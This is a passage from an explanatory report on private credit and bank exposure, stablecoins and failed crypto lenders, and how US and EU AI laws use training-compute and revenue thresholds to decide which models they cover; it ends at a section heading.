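A bank needs much less capital to lend to a fund than to make the fund's company loans itself. The table uses the vehicle described above, which has $100 of loans and $35 of investors' money. It applies the usual 100% risk weight for company loans and the American minimum of 20% for a securitisation.

| How the bank finances the $100 of loans | Bank lends | Risk weight | Capital at 8% | Loss on the loans before the bank loses anything |
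|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the loans itself | $100 | 100% | $8.00 | None |
| Lends to the vehicle, as an ordinary company loan | $65 | 100% | $5.20 | 35% |
| Lends to the vehicle, as the senior part of a securitisation | $65 | 20% | $1.04 | 35% |

According to the FSB, some banks use the last treatment. It reduces the capital a bank needs for each $100 it lends from $8 to $1.60. Research cited by the FSB found that banks could earn more on loans to BDCs than on direct loans to mid-sized companies. The reasons included the lower risk weight, historically low defaults and cheaper monitoring.

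There is a case for the low requirement. The loans would have to lose about 36% of their value to use up the investors' money and the bank's $1.04. If lenders recover 40% of what defaulting companies owe, 60% of the borrowers would have to default to cause a loss that large. A conduit's sponsor, by contrast, had guaranteed nearly all the losses from the first dollar. The fund's structure also puts about $36 of investors' and shareholders' money behind every $100 of loans, while a bank lending alone needs only $8.

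The saving is also too small to explain private credit by itself. On a $100 loan, holding $6.40 less capital saves the bank about 16 to 22 cents a year at Kashyap and colleagues' estimates of the cost of capital, and only 38 cents at the higher figure used earlier. Fund managers commonly charge investors 1% a year or more, and the borrower has to pay enough to cover that. Companies that accept such terms must be getting something that banks don't offer, or can't offer because of some rule other than the capital requirement.

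### Size and growth

The broadest figures for non-banks are a poor guide to how much lending has moved, because they include pension funds, insurers and ordinary investment funds. The FSB's annual survey (2025) put non-banks' assets at $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, up 9.4% in a year, twice the growth rate of banks. That was 51% of the world's financial assets, according to XBRL's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises* (2026). Private credit, as the FSB narrowly defines it, was $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, less than 1% of non-banks' assets.

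The private credit market in the United States has tripled since 2019, to about $1 trillion, and Britain's grew by an average of 17% a year over five years. Private credit is now about as large as the market for high-yield bonds, the publicly traded debt of companies with weak credit ratings.

Regulation alone does not easily explain this timing. By 2019 most of the post-crisis rules were in force, and Congress had relaxed some of them. The rules could have taken effect slowly, since managers need years to raise funds and build relationships with borrowers. The FSB lists several causes, including changes in bank regulation, low interest rates, the expansion of private equity, and borrowers' wish for quick loans on flexible terms.

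Changes in what companies own probably mattered too. Doerr (2026) argues in *Financing the digital economy* that private credit helped pay for the shift towards digital business after 2020 by lending against cash flows and intangible assets. A software company may have steady income from subscriptions but no factory for a lender to seize. Private lending to such a company is drift, since a bank might have been slow to lend to it even under the old rules. The 60% that Buchak and colleagues attribute to regulation covers mortgages up to 2015, so it can't be assumed to apply to these loans.

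### How much banks have lent to the funds

Estimates of bank lending to private credit funds differ by more than a factor of two. Authorities in five jurisdictions reported about $220 billion of such lending to the FSB, including unused credit lines. Estimates from commercial data range from about $270 billion to $500 billion. One private-sector analysis found $300 billion of loans at the largest American banks, another $155 billion of unused commitments, and $91 billion lent by the American branches of European banks.

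Some of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. The euro area figure covers a sample of 12 banks and counts only money that funds had already borrowed. British officials sorted the loans by hand and probably missed some. The definitions in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) show that American banks' filings put private credit funds in the same category as private equity funds. Counting the whole category therefore overstates lending to private credit funds, while separating them out requires some guesswork.

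Even the higher estimates are small compared with the assets of the banking system, but some banks lend far more than others. At the end of 2023, the median banking group in a Hong Kong study had lent private credit funds 0.2% of its assets, and the most exposed had lent 4.4%. For a bank whose equity is 8% of its assets, loans of that size would equal more than half its equity. The bank would lose far less than that on senior loans in an ordinary downturn, but it might have to lend much more just when cash was short.

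These figures exclude what banks lend directly to the same borrowers. About half the companies that borrow from private credit funds also have a relationship with a bank, typically a revolving credit line they can draw on when they need cash.

### Defaults and the failures of 2025 and 2026

In one study that the FSB cites, the outright default rate for private credit loans was about 1%. It rises to about 5% with "selective defaults", in which the lender changes the terms to help a borrower that would otherwise fail. The rate for high-yield bonds is similar when it also includes selective defaults.

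Other signs are less reassuring. By outside estimates, the typical borrower's debt is five to six times EBITDA, and perhaps closer to seven without optimistic adjustments to earnings. The 2013 guidance warned banks about debt above six times EBITDA. About 12% of loans let borrowers add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash, and about half of these let the borrower switch to this option later in the loan. In a study of BDC loans, the chance of missed payments in the next quarter was one to two percentage points higher when borrowers used the option, from a base of 3%.

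The failures of Tricolor and First Brands in September 2025 drew attention to this kind of lending. Tricolor sold used cars and lent to the buyers, many of whom had weak credit. First Brands made car parts and had borrowed heavily off its balance sheet. Fraud seems to have played some role in that autumn's failures, according to the FSB, but lenders had also failed to find out how much the companies owed. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned that more "cockroaches" would appear (quoted in mallowstreet's *FSB warns of 'difficult to detect' risks in private credit*).

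In some cases, banks had lent directly to a failed company, to private credit funds that had lent to it, and to other investors with money at risk. Creditors came from 11 jurisdictions, and some insurers had sold insurance against default. Markets recovered quickly, and the lenders were able to absorb their losses. The failures show that a bank could lose more when one company failed than its own loan to that company would suggest. They don't show that private credit funds choose borrowers less well than banks do, since both had lent to these companies.

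In early 2026 Market Financial Solutions, a British company that made short-term property loans, also collapsed. Like Tricolor, it was a non-bank lender funded by other institutions, and its failure left them trying to recover their money from its borrowers.

### The redemption limits of 2026

Investors in semi-liquid funds reacted by asking for their money back. In the first months of 2026, several funds received requests above their withdrawal limits, mostly from wealthy individuals. Requests at a $33 billion fund run by the asset manager Cliffwater came to 14% of the fund, according to press reports cited by the FSB. BlackRock and Morgan Stanley were among the firms that restricted withdrawals from a fund.

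Such a limit removes much of the advantage that investors in money market funds had if they left first. Suppose a fund values its 100 shares at a dollar each, but its loans are really worth only $95. If it redeems 40 shares at a dollar, the remaining 60 are worth 91.7 cents each. With a 5% limit, it redeems only five, and the remaining 95 are worth 94.7 cents each. The fund also has three months to collect repayments before the next redemption date, so it is less likely to have to sell loans at a bad price.

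But a limit gives investors a reason to ask for more than they want. If requests come to 14% and the fund pays 5%, each investor gets about 36 cents for every dollar she requests, so someone who needs $50,000 would have to request $140,000. The FSB thinks that applying the limits may have encouraged further requests. This resembles the money market funds of March 2020, although investors shouldn't keep cash they need for next week's payroll in a private credit fund.

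Infrequent valuation makes the problem worse. Managers often value their loans only once a quarter and with considerable discretion, so an official price can stay too high for months.

In the United States, individual investors' share of private credit assets rose from almost nothing to around 13% in a decade, though institutions still hold most of the market. If managers continue to attract households by offering easier withdrawals, more of the market will depend on withdrawal limits that were first seriously tested in 2026.

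### Has the risk left the banks?

One reassuring interpretation is that regulation has worked. Pension funds and insurers, which have agreed to wait years for their money, now largely hold the loans that insured deposits once funded. When a borrower defaults, these investors take the loss, and no bank needs rescuing. Private credit lending held steady in the pandemic while issuance of high-yield bonds and leveraged loans fell sharply, though governments were supporting the economy at the time. Dimon himself later wrote that private credit "probably does not present a systemic risk".

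On the other reading, the risk has stayed with the banks but is harder to see. Banks may finance the lenders that replace them, as Kim and colleagues found they did after 2013. Banks also pass risk to private credit funds through synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank keeps a group of loans but pays investors to cover some of the losses. If the fund that sells this protection has borrowed from another bank to fund it, part of the risk returns to the banking system. Bank lending to BDCs is also concentrated. In the supervisory data, five banks account for 63% of the amount promised, and ten for about 84%.

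Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the risk of losses with the risk of sudden demands for cash. The capital example suggests that most of the risk of losses has moved to investors, since a bank with a 35% cushion of investors' money to absorb losses first would lose money only in a disaster. The risk of sudden demands for cash has moved much less, because companies would draw on their revolving credit lines in a recession, funds would draw on theirs, and banks have promised to pay both. The conduits' sponsors faced similar demands in 2007.

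Funds can face demands for cash even when their investors cannot withdraw their money. In its October 2026 assessment, the IMF noted that some direct lending funds had committed to lend to their borrowers on demand, according to Mint's *AI, bond yields, cyber top IMF risks to global financial markets*. Borrowers might draw on these commitments just when the funds are short of cash. Pension funds and insurers might also need cash for margin calls on their derivatives, and those with a lot of private credit would have to sell other assets.

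*IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that the IMF proposed limiting leverage and liquidity mismatches in private credit, partly through capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposures. These requirements would apply to the banks that finance the funds, and supervisors already oversee those banks. They would have less effect on money that fund managers raise from insurers, which have different capital rules and supervisors.

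### What data would settle it

Supervisors can't yet tell how well either reading fits. Even the Federal Reserve has a limited view of non-banks and private credit (Vigna, 2026, *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box*). The FSB's proposed list of core measures includes bank lending by type of credit line, funds' leverage, and the frequency of redemptions.

Totals of this kind would help, but the disagreement is mostly about what happens when particular borrowers fail. Supervisors would need four things to settle it.

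- The loss that investors must bear before each bank loan to a fund loses money, and the value of the loans beneath it. This would show whether 35% is typical or only what the safer vehicles have.
- A common identifier for each borrower, so that a bank's own credit line to a company could be added to its share of loans through funds.
- Monthly records of how much funds and their borrowers draw from banks. A jump in both during a downturn would support the view that banks still bear the liquidity risk.
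- The debts and withdrawal rights of the investors behind each fund. An insurer with long-term annuities can wait, but an investor who has borrowed to buy her share may not be able to.

Europe's reporting system falls well short of this. Private credit funds have no category of their own, and a fund has to list only its five largest positions. Many private loans also lack a standard identifier. If a company with loans from six European funds and a credit line from a bank failed, supervisors would probably have to contact the lenders to find out how much the bank stood to lose.

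## Stablecoins and crypto lending, 2018–2026

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer tries to keep its price at a fixed amount of ordinary money, nearly always one dollar. Stablecoins circulate on public blockchains, so anyone can count them, but finding out who owns them is much harder. Ahmed and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Mapping Stablecoin Supply*, put the total at about $300 billion in August 2026. About $270 billion of that was backed by reserves, and two coins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, made up 95% of the reserve-backed supply. Ahmed and Bhattacharya could trace only about half of the reserve-backed coins to an exchange or another known venue.

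Stablecoins began as a tool for crypto traders, who needed something worth a dollar on exchanges that often had trouble getting bank accounts. Like the money market funds of the 1970s, they now raise the question of how far a firm without a bank licence may go in offering something that works like a deposit.

### How a reserve-backed stablecoin works

1. A trading firm with an account at the issuer sends it $10 million.
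2. The issuer creates 10 million coins for the firm and puts the money into bank deposits, Treasury bills and similar assets. These are the reserves.
3. The firm sells the coins on an exchange to households and other traders. From then on the coins change hands without the issuer.
4. A holder who wants dollars usually sells her coins on an exchange for whatever they fetch.
5. If the price there falls to 99 cents, the trading firm buys coins, returns them to the issuer for a dollar each and keeps the difference. Its buying pushes the price back up.

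Tether redeems its coins for dollars only in amounts of $100,000 or more, and only for customers it has checked. In *Stablecoin Runs and the Centralization of Arbitrage* (2023), Yiming Ma, Yao Zeng and Anthony Lee Zhang found that about six traders redeemed Tether's coins in an average month, compared with several hundred for USDC. They argue that having so few traders makes the coin's price less stable but a run less likely, because a holder who rushes to sell gets a worse price and so gains less by rushing.

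| | Bank deposit | Government money market fund share | Reserve-backed stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stands behind it | Mostly loans, plus the bank's capital | Short-term government debt and repo | Mostly short-term government debt, repo and bank deposits |
| Who can get a dollar from the issuer | Every depositor | Every shareholder | In practice, mostly large traders |
| Who gets the interest | The depositor gets what the bank chooses to pay | Shareholders, after fees | The issuer and its business partners |
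| Federal deposit insurance | Up to $250,000 | None | None |

A stablecoin is therefore much like a share in a government money market fund that pays no dividend. Circle's reserves earned $658 million in the third quarter of 2026, a yield of about 3.5%, according to *Stablecoins*, a German market report from that November. Circle owed none of this income to its coin holders.

Most stablecoin reserves end up as loans to the US government. Tether reported about $135 billion of Treasuries at the end of September 2025, including indirect holdings, and Circle keeps most of USDC's reserves in a government money market fund. These are large positions for single companies, but all reserve-backed stablecoins together are only about 4% as large as American government money market funds.

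### Interest accounts without a bank licence

Stablecoin holders who wanted a return had to lend out their coins. From 2018, crypto lenders offered accounts that looked like savings accounts. Celsius, BlockFi and Voyager became the best known of these lenders. Customers handed over bitcoin, stablecoins or other tokens and could normally withdraw them on demand or at short notice. Celsius advertised interest of up to 17% a year.

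The lenders earned this interest mainly by lending the coins to hedge funds and trading firms. Celsius also put money into bitcoin mining. A court-appointed examiner later found that it had spent at least $558 million buying its own token. BlockFi told customers that its loans to institutions were typically over-collateralised, meaning borrowers pledged more than they borrowed. The SEC found this was true of only 24% of those loans in 2019 and 16% in 2020.

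Bank supervisors had little authority over these firms, so securities regulators took the lead. They argued that an account paying interest from pooled lending is an investment, which a firm must register before selling it to the public. New Jersey moved against BlockFi in July 2021, and several states moved against Celsius that September. In February 2022 BlockFi agreed to pay $100 million to the SEC and 32 states and stopped opening interest accounts for Americans. Registration would have required the lenders to disclose more about their loans, but not to hold capital or cash against withdrawals.

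Escaping bank rules explains at most part of these lenders' growth. Banks could pay any interest rate they liked, unlike in the years of deposit-rate ceilings. The lenders could offer higher rates than banks because crypto traders would pay a lot to borrow and banks hardly served them. That demand was new, so some of the growth was drift. The lack of a capital requirement mattered more for what happened next than for the growth itself.

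### The failures of 2022

TerraUSD was also called a stablecoin, but it had no reserves of the kind described above. It relied instead on a second token, Luna. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, so in theory nobody would sell TerraUSD for less than a dollar. The system had to create an eightieth of a Luna for each TerraUSD swapped when Luna was at $80, and a hundred Luna when it was at one cent. Each wave of selling increased the supply of Luna and lowered its price, so the next wave would add even more.

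A linked lending scheme called Anchor paid close to 20% interest on TerraUSD, which helped the coin's supply grow to more than $18 billion. In May 2022 holders rushed to sell, and TerraUSD and Luna, the token that backed it, lost nearly all their value, about $40 billion in total. A foundation set up to defend TerraUSD's price held a few billion dollars of bitcoin, far less than it needed. The episode is poor evidence about coins backed by Treasury bills, because Luna had value only as long as people trusted TerraUSD.

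The collapse badly damaged the lenders, though. It helped ruin Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund that had borrowed widely from them. Voyager had lent the fund about $650 million, equal to more than a third of the roughly $1.8 billion it owed customers, and filed for bankruptcy on 5 July. Celsius stopped withdrawals on 12 June and filed for bankruptcy a month later, owing customers about $4.7 billion, with assets about $1.2 billion short of its debts.

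BlockFi survived the summer on a credit line from the exchange FTX. FTX failed in November with about $1 billion of BlockFi's money stuck at FTX and its sister firm, Alameda Research. BlockFi then filed for bankruptcy too, listing more than 100,000 creditors and debts of $1 billion to $10 billion.

In January 2023, the judge in the Celsius case ruled that about $4.2 billion of coins in Celsius's interest accounts belonged to the company, which left the account holders as unsecured creditors. Many customers had thought the coins were still theirs. Voyager had told its customers that federal deposit insurance protected them. The insurance would have covered cash at Voyager's bank if the bank had failed, but it didn't cover money that Voyager lost.

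### USDC's weekend below a dollar

The first serious test of a large reserve-backed coin was a bank failure. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March 2023, and Circle announced that evening that $3.3 billion of USDC's roughly $40 billion in reserves was still at the bank, nearly all of it above the insurance limit. By Saturday USDC had fallen as low as about 87 cents.

Even if Circle had lost the whole $3.3 billion and every holder had shared the loss, each coin would have been worth about 92 cents, so the known loss does not justify a price of 87 cents. That price makes sense if sellers expected other holders to redeem first, since about $14.6 billion of redemptions at a full dollar would have reduced the remaining coins to that value. But a good part of the drop probably happened because coins were hard to convert into dollars that weekend. Banks were closed, so a trader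 who bought at 87 cents could not redeem until Monday, and the exchange Coinbase had suspended its own one-for-one conversion.

On Saturday Circle promised to make up any shortfall from its own money. On Sunday evening the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC was back near a dollar on Monday. The guarantee for the bank's depositors also rescued USDC's holders. Ahmed and Bhattacharya found that exchanges had held 15% of USDC and accounted for 40% of the outflows during the run.

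### What the American and European laws require

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025, is the first American federal law on stablecoins. It takes effect on 18 January 2027. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to stablecoins since June 2024.

| | GENIUS Act | MiCA, for coins tied to one currency |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue | Subsidiaries of insured banks, and firms approved by a federal regulator or a state | Banks and licensed electronic-money institutions |
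| Reserves | At least a dollar per coin in cash, bank deposits, Treasuries with 93 days or less to run, repo against Treasuries, or government money market funds | At least 30% in bank deposits, or 60% for the most significant coins, and the rest in safe, liquid assets in the same currency |
| Redemption | Generally within two business days, under the main federal rule | At face value, at any time |
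| Who may not pay interest | Issuers | Issuers and crypto service providers |

The OCC, the national bank supervisor, published the final version of the main federal rule on 21 October 2026. It will also approve non-bank issuers that want a federal licence. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* explains that a state-licensed issuer must move to federal oversight once it has more than $10 billion of coins outstanding, unless it gets a waiver.

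The OCC first proposed giving issuers seven days to pay whenever redemption requests exceeded 10% of a coin's supply within 24 hours. Commenters objected that an automatic delay could add to the stress, as the 30% threshold for money market funds seems to have done in March 2020. Under the final rule, an issuer that reaches 10% must notify the OCC and request any extra time. Holders may still want to redeem before the OCC grants a delay, but they can't count on one starting at a known threshold.

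The rule is less strict about banks than one might expect after Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. An issuer must keep at least 5% of its reserves immediately available and may generally hold no more than 40% with any one counterparty. For a coin the size of USDC in March 2023, the 40% limit would be $16 billion, nearly five times what Circle, USDC's issuer, had at Silicon Valley Bank. European law ties issuers to banks more deliberately, by requiring them to keep a minimum share of their reserves in bank deposits.

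### Who may pay interest

The GENIUS Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying holders interest or yield in any form, "whether in cash, tokens, or other consideration" (OCC proposal, quoted in A&O Shearman's *OCC issues proposed rules to implement the GENIUS Act*). Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Stablecoin Rules* (2026) notes that the ban does not expressly cover interest paid by anyone else. Circle and Coinbase already had an arrangement that fit this gap before the law existed.

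Suppose a customer keeps $1,000 of USDC at Coinbase and the reserves earn 3.5%, or $35 a year. Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that Circle passes all the income on coins held at Coinbase to Coinbase and splits the income on other coins equally with it. Coinbase can pay the customer up to $35 as a "reward". She receives a return on the reserves for holding the coin, but Circle pays her nothing. Circle paid Coinbase $908 million in 2024.

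In Kane's terms this is avoidance, and the OCC at first tried to stop it. Its proposal presumed that an issuer was breaking the ban if it had an arrangement with an affiliate or related firm that paid interest to holders, though the issuer could have tried to rebut the presumption. Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act* identifies two targets, the Circle–Coinbase arrangement and a similar one between the issuer Paxos and PayPal.

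Banks wanted the gap closed because the difference in returns is large. AP's *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards, say federal bank regulators* compares Coinbase's rate of up to 3.5% with 0.38% on the average savings account. The difference on $10,000 is up to $312 a year, compared with the $825 a saver could gain by moving to a money market fund in 1981. The banks argued that savers would leave and that banks would have less to lend. Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* article reports that, during White House talks in February 2026, they cited an industry analysis in which $6.6 trillion of deposits could move into stablecoins. Consumer groups sided with the banks because they feared that people would mistake rewards for interest on an insured account.

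The crypto firms replied that rewards benefit consumers, that Congress had banned only issuers from making such payments, and that the banks' real concern was competition. Coinbase had a lot at stake, since it made about $1.35 billion from stablecoins in 2025.

The $6.6 trillion figure is hard to take seriously as a forecast, because it is more than twenty times the value of all stablecoins. Savers who accept 0.38% could already earn far more in a money market fund, and have chosen not to. Total stablecoin supply had been flat since October 2025, even though exchanges kept paying rewards. Ahmed and Bhattacharya infer that the half of the supply they could not trace probably earns nothing, which suggests most holders are not looking for yield.

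Rewards seem to affect where people keep their coins. Coinbase's share of all USDC rose from 5% in 2022 to 20–22% by early 2026, though its other services may have helped.

Money that moves from deposits into stablecoins may also stay in the banking system. If an issuer uses a saver's $1,000 to buy a Treasury bill from an investment fund, the fund then has $1,000 in its bank account. But the fund's bank is probably large, and the saver's may have been a small one that lent locally. The banks' argument is therefore more convincing for community banks than for bank lending as a whole.

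### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Congress tried to settle the matter in the CLARITY Act, a much broader bill on crypto markets that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. In March 2026 two senators proposed a compromise that would ban rewards for simply holding a stablecoin but allow them for activity such as payments. Coinbase refused to support it. A Senate committee approved a version of the bill in May, but in a procedural vote on 15 September it received only 49 of the 60 votes it needed, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation*. By then rewards were not the only obstacle. According to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026), the final straw was President Trump's own crypto wealth and the dispute it provoked over ethics rules.

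Five weeks later, the OCC dropped its presumption against third-party rewards because it judged that the presumption would have caught some harmless arrangements and missed some harmful ones. It will now look at each case, and an official quoted in The Block's *First out the gate* (2026) said it could pursue "a clear evasion". The American Bankers Association objected that acting after deposits had left was the wrong approach, while the Blockchain Association said the final rule was closer to the statute's wording. The Block's *American Bankers Association accuses OCC of undermining Congress* (2026) also quotes the investment bank TD Cowen, which expects uncertainty until courts rule and warns that a later Comptroller may define evasion differently.

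In December 2026 an exchange may pay rewards, but neither it nor the issuer can be sure how much cooperation the OCC will allow. The Clarity Act's backers expected little from the rest of the session. Asked what Congress could realistically achieve, Senator Bernie Moreno answered "Zero. Zero." (The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026)). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and two House Democrats have said they want to try again.

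Many of the rules implementing the GENIUS Act are also unfinished. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the credit union regulator have only proposed theirs, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026). The FDIC expects to finish its main rules before the law takes effect.

### New shadow banks or narrow banks?

*Taming Wildcat Stablecoins* (2021), by Gary Gorton and Jeffery Zhang, compared stablecoins with the paper notes that American banks issued before the Civil War. Those notes often traded below face value because a shopkeeper could not be sure that a distant bank would honour them. Gorton and Zhang argued that private money works well only when people accept it without asking questions about the issuer. Stablecoins did not meet that standard, and their holders could run as the creditors of earlier shadow banks had.

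The usual reply is that a fully reserved stablecoin can pay everyone because it is a narrow bank, meaning one that holds only cash and very short-term government debt against the money it owes. If interest rates jump by a percentage point, a Treasury bill with 93 days to run loses about 0.25% of its value. An issuer with only such bills and no capital could still pay about 99.75 cents on each one-dollar coin. By contrast, a conduit that funded five-year assets with 30-day paper had to refinance them repeatedly before they matured.

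Gorton and Zhang disagree with this reply less than they seem to. Among other remedies, they proposed requiring issuers to hold a dollar of Treasuries or central bank reserves for every coin, or to become insured banks. The GENIUS Act mostly adopts the first proposal. The important exception is that it also lets issuers hold reserves in uninsured bank deposits, which caused the trouble in 2023.

Tether is further from a narrow bank. In September 2025 it reported $12.9 billion of gold and $9.9 billion of bitcoin among its reserves, which exceeded its liabilities by $6.8 billion in total. A 30% fall in the price of both would have wiped out that excess, and bitcoin has fallen by more than that many times. A year later the excess was about $8 billion, against $183.5 billion of liabilities. Neither gold nor bitcoin is a permitted reserve under the GENIUS Act. American exchanges and similar firms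 must stop dealing in non-compliant coins from July 2028, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), so Tether will have to meet the American standard or lose those outlets.

On the evidence so far, Celsius, BlockFi and Voyager fit the term "shadow bank" exactly, but a reserve-backed stablecoin fits it only to the extent that its issuer holds reserves in anything other than short-term government debt. Evidence from autumn 2026 gives the issuers some support. Partz reports in *Stablecoin redemptions hit $12B in 30 days, echoing 2022 bear market* that net redemptions were about $12 billion in the 30 days to 13 November, which reduced the supply of both USDT and USDC by about 4%. But this was a mild test compared with the two big runs on institutional prime funds, in each of which investors withdrew 30% of the funds' assets.

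If an issuer fails, its holders have first claim on the reserves. They have no deposit insurance, and the FDIC has proposed to confirm that insurance on an issuer's bank deposits does not pass through to them (Altcoinlog's *FDIC on failed stablecoin issuers* (2026)). Most issuers would go through an ordinary bankruptcy. The Act seems to put the FDIC in charge if the issuer is an uninsured national bank, but it does not specify how the process would work or who would pay. The FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, asked Congress on 1 December to clarify this and argued that the deposit insurance fund should not bear the cost, since such banks pay nothing into it (The Block's *FDIC chair says insurance fund should not cover uninsured stablecoin-issuing bank failures* (2026)). Even with good reserves, a delay as long as the Reserve Primary Fund's would be hard on holders who need the money for expenses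 such as rent.

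## How AI laws decide which models and companies they cover, 2023–2026

Financial rules usually cover a firm because of its licence or the size of its balance sheet. Most AI laws start instead from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one multiplication or addition. Some laws add a test of the developer's revenue or spending.

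### Counting operations

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It learns from tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. That gives the standard estimate:

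*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the usual American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of this size.

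The estimate is rough. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count, and a developer has to add any later training separately. Someone who knows the size of a data centre and the length of a training run can check whether a developer's figure is plausible. For example, 10,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days.

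Lawmakers wanted to cover models that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and a developer knows in advance how much compute it will use, whereas dangerous abilities may show up only in tests of the finished model. A high compute threshold also spares universities and small firms, which can't afford such large training runs. In its comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended using compute as an initial filter.

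Compute is only loosely linked to capability, because better methods and distillation can produce similar ability with much less compute. Maldonado argues in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the figures lawmakers chose have no strong technical basis.

### Washington and Brussels

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. A company that trained a model above it, or planned to, had to tell the government about its plans, its security and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The Secretary of Commerce could revise both thresholds.

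Biden's order applied to training runs as well as finished models, but no model above its threshold of 10^26 operations was publicly available while it was in force. No model on the market had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order, according to Maldonado. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the month before xAI released Grok 3, the first model to pass the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives every provider of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training the model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

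1. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it.
2. It can argue at the same time that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.
3. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but in general only after six months.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can consider the model's test results and number of users, among other factors. This power resembles the American council's power to designate non-banks, except that the EU also has a numerical threshold. A developer that stops just short of 10^25 therefore gains less certainty than a bank that stops just short of $10 billion in assets.

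The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Under the Act, it must take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware. The threshold was still 10^25 in Maldonado's overview, written after Illinois passed its law in 2026.

The Act left open what happens when one company modifies another's model. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission proposed counting the second company as a provider if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the threshold instead. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adapts a model with a little extra training, takes far less compute.

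### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed the first state bill of this kind, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

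A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but requires much less. Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish information about its new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the bill and approved of its focus on large companies.

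The statute's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, count the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. The law covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that lightly modifies another developer's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the law.

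LawAI had warned that legislators would probably leave updating mechanisms out of California's AI laws unless somebody championed them. SB 53 includes only a weak one, in which a state department reviews the definitions each year but only the legislature can change them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had the same 10^26 threshold, with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost minimum and the coverage of distilled models with California's wording.

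Dropping the cost floor made the law broader. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. At $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million, and the original wording would not have covered the model, even though its capabilities were the same. Removing distilled models from the law narrowed it, since a developer can make one with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

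The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York put the office that will oversee it in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which matches California's definition of a frontier model. It also requires outside audits to check that developers follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The Illinois House passed it unanimously despite opposition from tech trade groups. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, which suggests that the largest developers didn't expect the law to burden them much.

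AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A similar Utah bill with the same thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million failed after the White House told the state senate it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

The states' compute threshold was meant to cover only a handful of models, but it will soon cover many more. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As more models cross the threshold, the $500 million revenue test will increasingly determine which companies have the heavier duties.

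### The FRONTIER Act

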